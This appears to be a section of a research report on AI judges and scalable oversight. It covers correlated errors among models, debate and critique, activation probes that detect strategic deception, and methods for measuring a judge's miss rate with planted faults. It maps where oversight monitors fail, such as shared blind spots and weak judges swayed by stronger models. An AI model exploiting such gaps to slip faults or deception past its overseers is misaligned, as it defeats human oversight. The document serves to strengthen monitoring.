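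More capable models tend to share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies.

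When Kim and colleagues marked models against another model's answers, that model overrated those less accurate than itself and underrated those more accurate. This matches the earlier example of a judge who marks exams against their own answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what independent models would reach:

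similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 80% accurate would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if their errors were independent. If they agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. This bias can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

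Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with capability, but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, replacing every judge on a panel with a better one will lower each judge's error rate but make the remaining errors more likely to coincide.

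Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. They were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

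Weaker judges can add information that stronger ones lack. The average correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, because the small judges also made many errors. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% while those three scored 68.0%.

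Panels do not always beat their best member. In Kohli's study, the nine judges together were 72.0% accurate on one dataset, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), but on another the panel was only 77.7% accurate, compared with 84.2% for the best judge. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

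### Debate and critique

A critic could have helped the judge with the physics answer described earlier. The judge overlooked the claim that the squares of +1 and −1 add up to 1, but if another model had pointed to that line, the judge could have checked it with simple arithmetic. A critique can let a judge check one step instead of searching a whole solution. This is also why instructions about what to check helped the judges in Xu's experiments so much.

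How much a critic helps a weaker judge depends on how many mistakes the critic finds. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B missed 83% of a strong generator's mistakes. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a critic finds 60% of the mistakes and the judge confirms 90% of those, so that together they catch 54%. If the judge misses 83% of the remaining 46%, the overall miss rate falls to about 38%. If the critic shares most of the generator's blind spots and finds only 20% of the mistakes, the miss rate falls only to about 68%. A critic that raises convincing but false objections will also increase false alarms.

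Debate adds a second model that can answer such objections. The two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks one. Proponents hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage.

The early evidence on debate came mostly from experiments in which the judges lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for people. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so debate gave the judges evidence as well as arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also found that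 debate helped when the judge could not read the source text. On tasks without hidden information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

Newer results are also less encouraging when the judge lacks skill. In Elasky and colleagues' study, a stronger model's arguments made judges more likely to agree with it whether or not it was right. This can raise accuracy without improving error detection. If Gemini 3 Flash had accepted all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the study's visual puzzles, it would have been right five times as often as when it solved them itself, but would have missed all of the stronger model's mistakes. In Engels and colleagues' debate game, the overseer's estimated success rate was barely above chance when the capability gap was large.

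Researchers who test debate should therefore report how often the judge accepts wrong answers, not just its overall accuracy. Debate also cannot help with a mistake that neither debater recognises, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that two leading models will often miss the same mistakes. A debater from a different model family may catch more of them, even if it is somewhat weaker.

### Reading the generator's activations

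A very small judge can benefit from a much more capable model's understanding by using that model's internal activations. The linear probes described earlier do this by giving each token a score, a weighted sum of the generator's activations. Developers find the weights by training the probe on activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless conversations. The probe cannot interpret text itself, but when "food flavorings" refers to chemical reagents, the generator's activations may reflect that meaning, and a weighted sum may be enough to detect it.

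Anthropic's probe, which resisted attacks almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, is the best evidence from a deployed system. Probes have also shown promise for detecting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chats, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive, so it would work better as the first stage of a cascade than as the final judge.

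*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that existing probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and 20 tokens score 5 while the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a text of 200 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 100,000. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. The paper's new designs handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training examples to work well across other kinds of change.

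A probe can also learn the wrong feature. If all the harmful training examples are about chemistry and the harmless ones are not, it may detect chemistry rather than harm. Developers therefore need harmless examples on the same topics, as they do for classifiers that read text.

Activations are most useful when the generator represents the fault, as it may when it knowingly deceives a user. They are less likely to reveal an honest error. If the generator mistakes an invalid proof step for a valid one, its activations may contain no sign that the step is wrong.

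## How to measure a judge when no stronger judge exists

To measure a judge's miss rate, a developer needs a set of bad outputs and independent evidence that they are bad. That evidence is scarcest when the generator is better at the task than every person and model available to label its work.

Reading a random sample of accepted outputs is rarely enough. In the first section's example, the judge accepted 9,712 outputs, of which ten were harmful. A random sample of 300 would have only a 27% chance of including any of the ten, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Comparing judges with one another takes less work, but it cannot show whether any of them is correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compared candidate judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, acknowledges this limitation.

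### Where the true labels come from

An answer key lets evaluators check a judge's verdicts on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but some keys are wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The 63 wrong keys are only about 1% of the questions, but such errors matter more as generators improve.

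Suppose the answer key is wrong on 1% of 1,000 questions. A generator that is right 98% of the time makes about 20 real mistakes, and the key also marks about ten of its correct answers wrong. A perfect judge would accept those ten and so appear to miss a third of the generator's mistakes. If the generator were right 70% of the time, the same judge would appear to miss only about 2%.

Running a program against tests has the opposite weakness, because a faulty program may pass. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few cases in which an AI judge was marked wrong for rightly rejecting a function that had passed its tests. If the judge had missed the fault too, it would have been marked correct. Tests therefore tend to hide a judge's mistakes on the subtlest faults.

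Some faults are discovered only after people have used an output. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unfamiliar misbehaviour from the way users respond. OpenAI also built new tests from failures it saw during internal use of its model for long tasks. These faults are real, but they include only those somebody noticed, so they leave out wrong answers that convince both the judge and the user.

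Expert panels can label work that has no answer key or test, but they miss faults too. Suppose experts find 70 of 100 faults, and a judge catches 63 of those 70 but only 6 of the 30 that the experts missed. The judge's miss rate is 10% when measured against the panel's labels, but its true miss rate is 31%. The panel also records a false alarm whenever the judge catches a fault that the experts missed.

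Panel labels also tend to leave out the hardest cases. For *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a study of judges that check scientific images, three experts labelled 300 items, and the researchers used only the unanimous cases as the reference. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the labeller could mark a case as uncertain, and the researchers excluded those cases from the scores. Both choices make the labels cleaner, but they probably also leave cases that are easier for judges.

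*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends testing whether experts agree with one another before testing whether a judge agrees with them. This catches vague standards but misses any fault that all the experts overlook. Experts can also become unavailable. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less and less feasible as the organisers lose access to those experts. When human labels are scarce, some researchers use a model to supply the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39.

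The experts may also get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the skills needed to oversee them. It also cites experienced developers who assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests. A panel of such people might repeat the tests' mistakes.

### Planting faults

A developer can test a judge without a stronger one by adding a fault to a sound output. The developer will know where the fault is, even if they could not have found it in someone else's work.

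Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Imitation* to test AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 257 papers from AI conferences and made 1,164 altered versions, each with one planted contradiction. A model first mapped how each paper's claims and evidence depended on one another, so the researchers could distinguish contradictions of main claims from contradictions of minor details. Their own system, which wrote four reviews of each paper, caught more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims.

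The same system did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases, and exactly that problem in 16%. Part of the gap arose because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning papers, and because some withdrawal notes were vague. One note cited only a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that doubted the proof of Lemma 9 did not count as an exact match. But the planted contradictions were probably also easier to find, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

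Planted faults can look natural without being representative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of machine-written faulty programs for students' work. But two kinds of clean logical bug made up 68% of the machine-written faults, while the students' errors were messier and more varied.

People and models can also plant only the faults they are able to produce. The strongest generator might be able to write subtler faults than any person or other model, but a developer who distrusts it cannot be sure that the faults it writes are the subtlest it can produce.

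### What 300 caught faults prove

Suppose a judge catches all 300 planted faults in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the test rules out a miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one.

If a judge misses nothing in *n* cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it misses fewer than one fault in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. If it misses three of 300, the limit rises from about 1% to about 2.6%. Xu reports the same kind of limit for the judges that scored 100% when they had the customer's true value and a rule for comparing it. With 80 trials of each kind, a perfect score supports only the claim that the true rate is at least 95.5%, using a slightly stricter two-sided interval.

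The cases also have to be independent. If a developer plants five similar faults in each of 60 documents, a judge that catches one will probably catch the others. If the results within a document have an average correlation of 0.5, each group of five counts as about 1.7 independent cases under the first section's formula for effective votes. The 300 cases count as 100, and the limit rises from 1% to 3%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) handled this problem by grouping its results into 145 clusters, one for each planted error.

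Even a perfect score on planted faults covers only faults like them. If 80% of natural faults resemble the planted ones and the judge misses half of the rest, it misses at least 10% of all natural faults.

### How many labels a judge can save

True labels are expensive, so evaluators often collect a few and use a judge to label the rest. They measure the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then subtract that bias from the judge's average score on a much larger set. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many true labels this method can save when estimating a generator's accuracy.

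A judge's verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for any unbiased method, the share of labels saved is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. This limit holds even with unlimited verdicts. They also proved that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the generator, so such a judge can save at most half the labels.

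The reason is that a good generator makes few mistakes, and such a judge makes at least as many. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Most labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 200 | 100 | 44% |
| 50 misses and 50 false alarms | 100 | 50 | 20% |
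| 100 misses | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At least half the flags are mistaken, and you need true labels to find out how many. As the generator's mistakes become rarer, the best case approaches 50%. All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge will save any labels.

The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that the developer labels a random sample, and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. The last assumption is reasonable for questions with one answer and no answer key. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge of such questions as solving them itself and comparing answers. The assumption fails for factoring or formal proofs, where a weak judge can be almost perfect. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit loosens, and the judge could reduce the number of labels needed by up to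 three-quarters.

In Dorner and colleagues' main tests on MMLU and a set of chatbot conversations, using a model as the judge saved less than half the labels, and often far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat, but the savings were still below half when the generator was stronger than the judge.

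### Why old error rates mislead

A developer might hope to save labels another way, by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every generator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's scores with a formula that amounts to

share of good outputs = (share accepted − miss rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge missed 30% of an old generator's mistakes and wrongly rejected 5% of its good outputs, and it now accepts 90% of a new generator's outputs. The formula gives 0.60/0.65, so about 92% of the new outputs appear to be good. But if the judge misses 80% of the new generator's mistakes and still rejects 5% of its good outputs, the true figure is 0.10/0.15, or about 67%.

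Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using one set of judge error rates for two models reversed their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a balanced accuracy of about 69% on Qwen's answers but only 55% on Gemma's. Correcting the scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. Another correction method got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

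### When the best judge overall misses omissions

A single accuracy figure can also hide a judge's weakness at detecting one kind of error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven judges to choose between a correct answer and a version with one planted error. The error was an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification that mattered. The table shows the accuracy of two of the judges on 245 difficult items.

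| Judge | Overall | Invented facts | Exaggerated claims | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 82.2% | 96.1% | 70.5% |

Sonnet had the best overall accuracy of the seven judges but was worse than the smaller Haiku at noticing omissions. A company that needs a judge for contracts, where a missing exception can change the meaning, could choose the wrong model if it looked only at overall accuracy.

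However, Li and colleagues picked those 245 items because at least one of the seven judges got them wrong, which can distort comparisons between the judges. On 139 items chosen without reference to the judges' errors, Sonnet scored 36.7% on omissions and Haiku 33.3%, but there were only 30 omission items, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Sonnet still had the highest overall accuracy (76.3%). The best scores on omissions came from Llama-3.3-70B (56.7%), which ranked fifth overall, and GPT-4o-mini (51.7%), which ranked last.

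Guessing would score 50%, so those two judges may not have been good at noticing omissions. It is safer to conclude that a judge can lead on overall accuracy and still do no better than guessing on one kind of fault. The scores also depended on which model wrote the errors. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on a set written by Claude than on one written by GPT-4o, even though the errors had been rated equally subtle.

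### A benchmark that two AI judges wrongly approved

Developers may be tempted to have strong models check the test itself, as Xu did with an early version of the data-leak benchmark. Each of its 40 parts had two handwritten values, the customer's and someone else's, that were meant to be equally plausible. Two frontier models independently judged all 40 pairs impossible to decide from a single session.

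Xu then counted how often the other person's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking of the two. This happened in 25 of the 28 comparable pairs, when about half would be expected without bias. The chance of an unbiased split at least that uneven, in either direction, is about 1 in 36,000. A judge could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, without any evidence of a leak.

Correcting the bias overturned three of Xu's findings. One model that had seemed impossible to help reached 79%, and reasoning, which had appeared to do harm, turned out to help. Judges that had scored 90% when given the customer's true value dropped to 68.2%, because they had partly relied on the size of the values. The bias was a pattern across pairs, so each pair may have looked reasonable on its own. The random draws described earlier rule out such a pattern in the final version.

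More data may not expose a faulty test. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that a length limit had silently cut off one model's texts in a test set and created a false effect. Larger samples, a replication, a plausible explanation and a controlled experiment each made the effect more convincing. The researchers found the fault only by inspecting the texts by hand.

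### A proposed test plan

The following plan is a proposal based on this evidence, not an established procedure. In the example, a company uses one judge to review code from an older generator, its current one and a new one it is about to release. All the results are invented.

1. **Plant faults in each generator's own code.** The company starts with code that has passed the best checks available. People and models from at least two developers write the faults, including omissions, so that the result does not depend on one author's habits. Each piece of code gets one fault, and no fault is a near copy of another.
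2. **Sort the faults by subtlety before the judge sees them.** An obvious fault is visible in a single line. A moderate one requires comparing two parts of the program, and a subtle one requires working out behaviour that the code does not state. Sorting by the judge's own errors would repeat the problem with Li and colleagues' 245 items.
3. **Look for giveaways.** The company checks whether a simple rule, such as flagging the longer version, beats chance, and reads a sample by hand. It can also borrow a method from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), in which a model sees a constructed transcript beside a real one and picks the more realistic.
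4. **Run the judge as in normal use.** It sees the faulty code mixed with sound code, and nobody uses these cases to adjust its prompt. The company reports miss rates and false alarm rates, not correlations, which can fall merely because strong generators' outputs are so alike.
5. **Compare with natural faults.** The company keeps a separate record of faults that users, experts or later failures reveal. If the judge misses more of these than of the planted ones, the company uses the higher rate.

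Before seeing any results, the company also decides when it will stop relying on the judge. It will stop if the upper 95% limit on the miss rate reaches 10% for obvious or moderate faults, or 25% for subtle ones. The table shows the misses among 300 faults of each kind, with the upper 95% limit in brackets.

| Generator | Obvious | Moderate | Subtle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0 (1%) | 6 (4%) | 24 (11%) | Rely on the judge |
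| Current | 0 (1%) | 15 (8%) | 60 (24%) | Rely on the judge |
| New | 6 (4%) | 30 (13%) | 135 (50%) | Do not rely on the judge |

The limits apply to the generator as a whole, because in normal use nobody knows in advance how subtle a fault will be. A company that could not tolerate missing a fifth of subtle faults would set a stricter limit, and the current generator would fail too. The judge must also stay below a limit on false alarms, or it could pass by flagging every output.

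A judge that fails the test can still screen the new generator's code, but the code it accepts now needs another check before release. The company can also give the judge more evidence or retrain it on the new generator's outputs, which improved the judges that Singh and colleagues studied. It then has to test the revised judge on fresh faults.

The company repeats the test whenever the generator changes, which requires planting 900 new faults. It also repeats the test if it starts using the judge's verdicts to select outputs or train the generator, this time with outputs produced under that selection or training. If nobody can write convincing subtle faults for a new generator, the company should treat that part of the test as failed rather than reuse the old generator's result.
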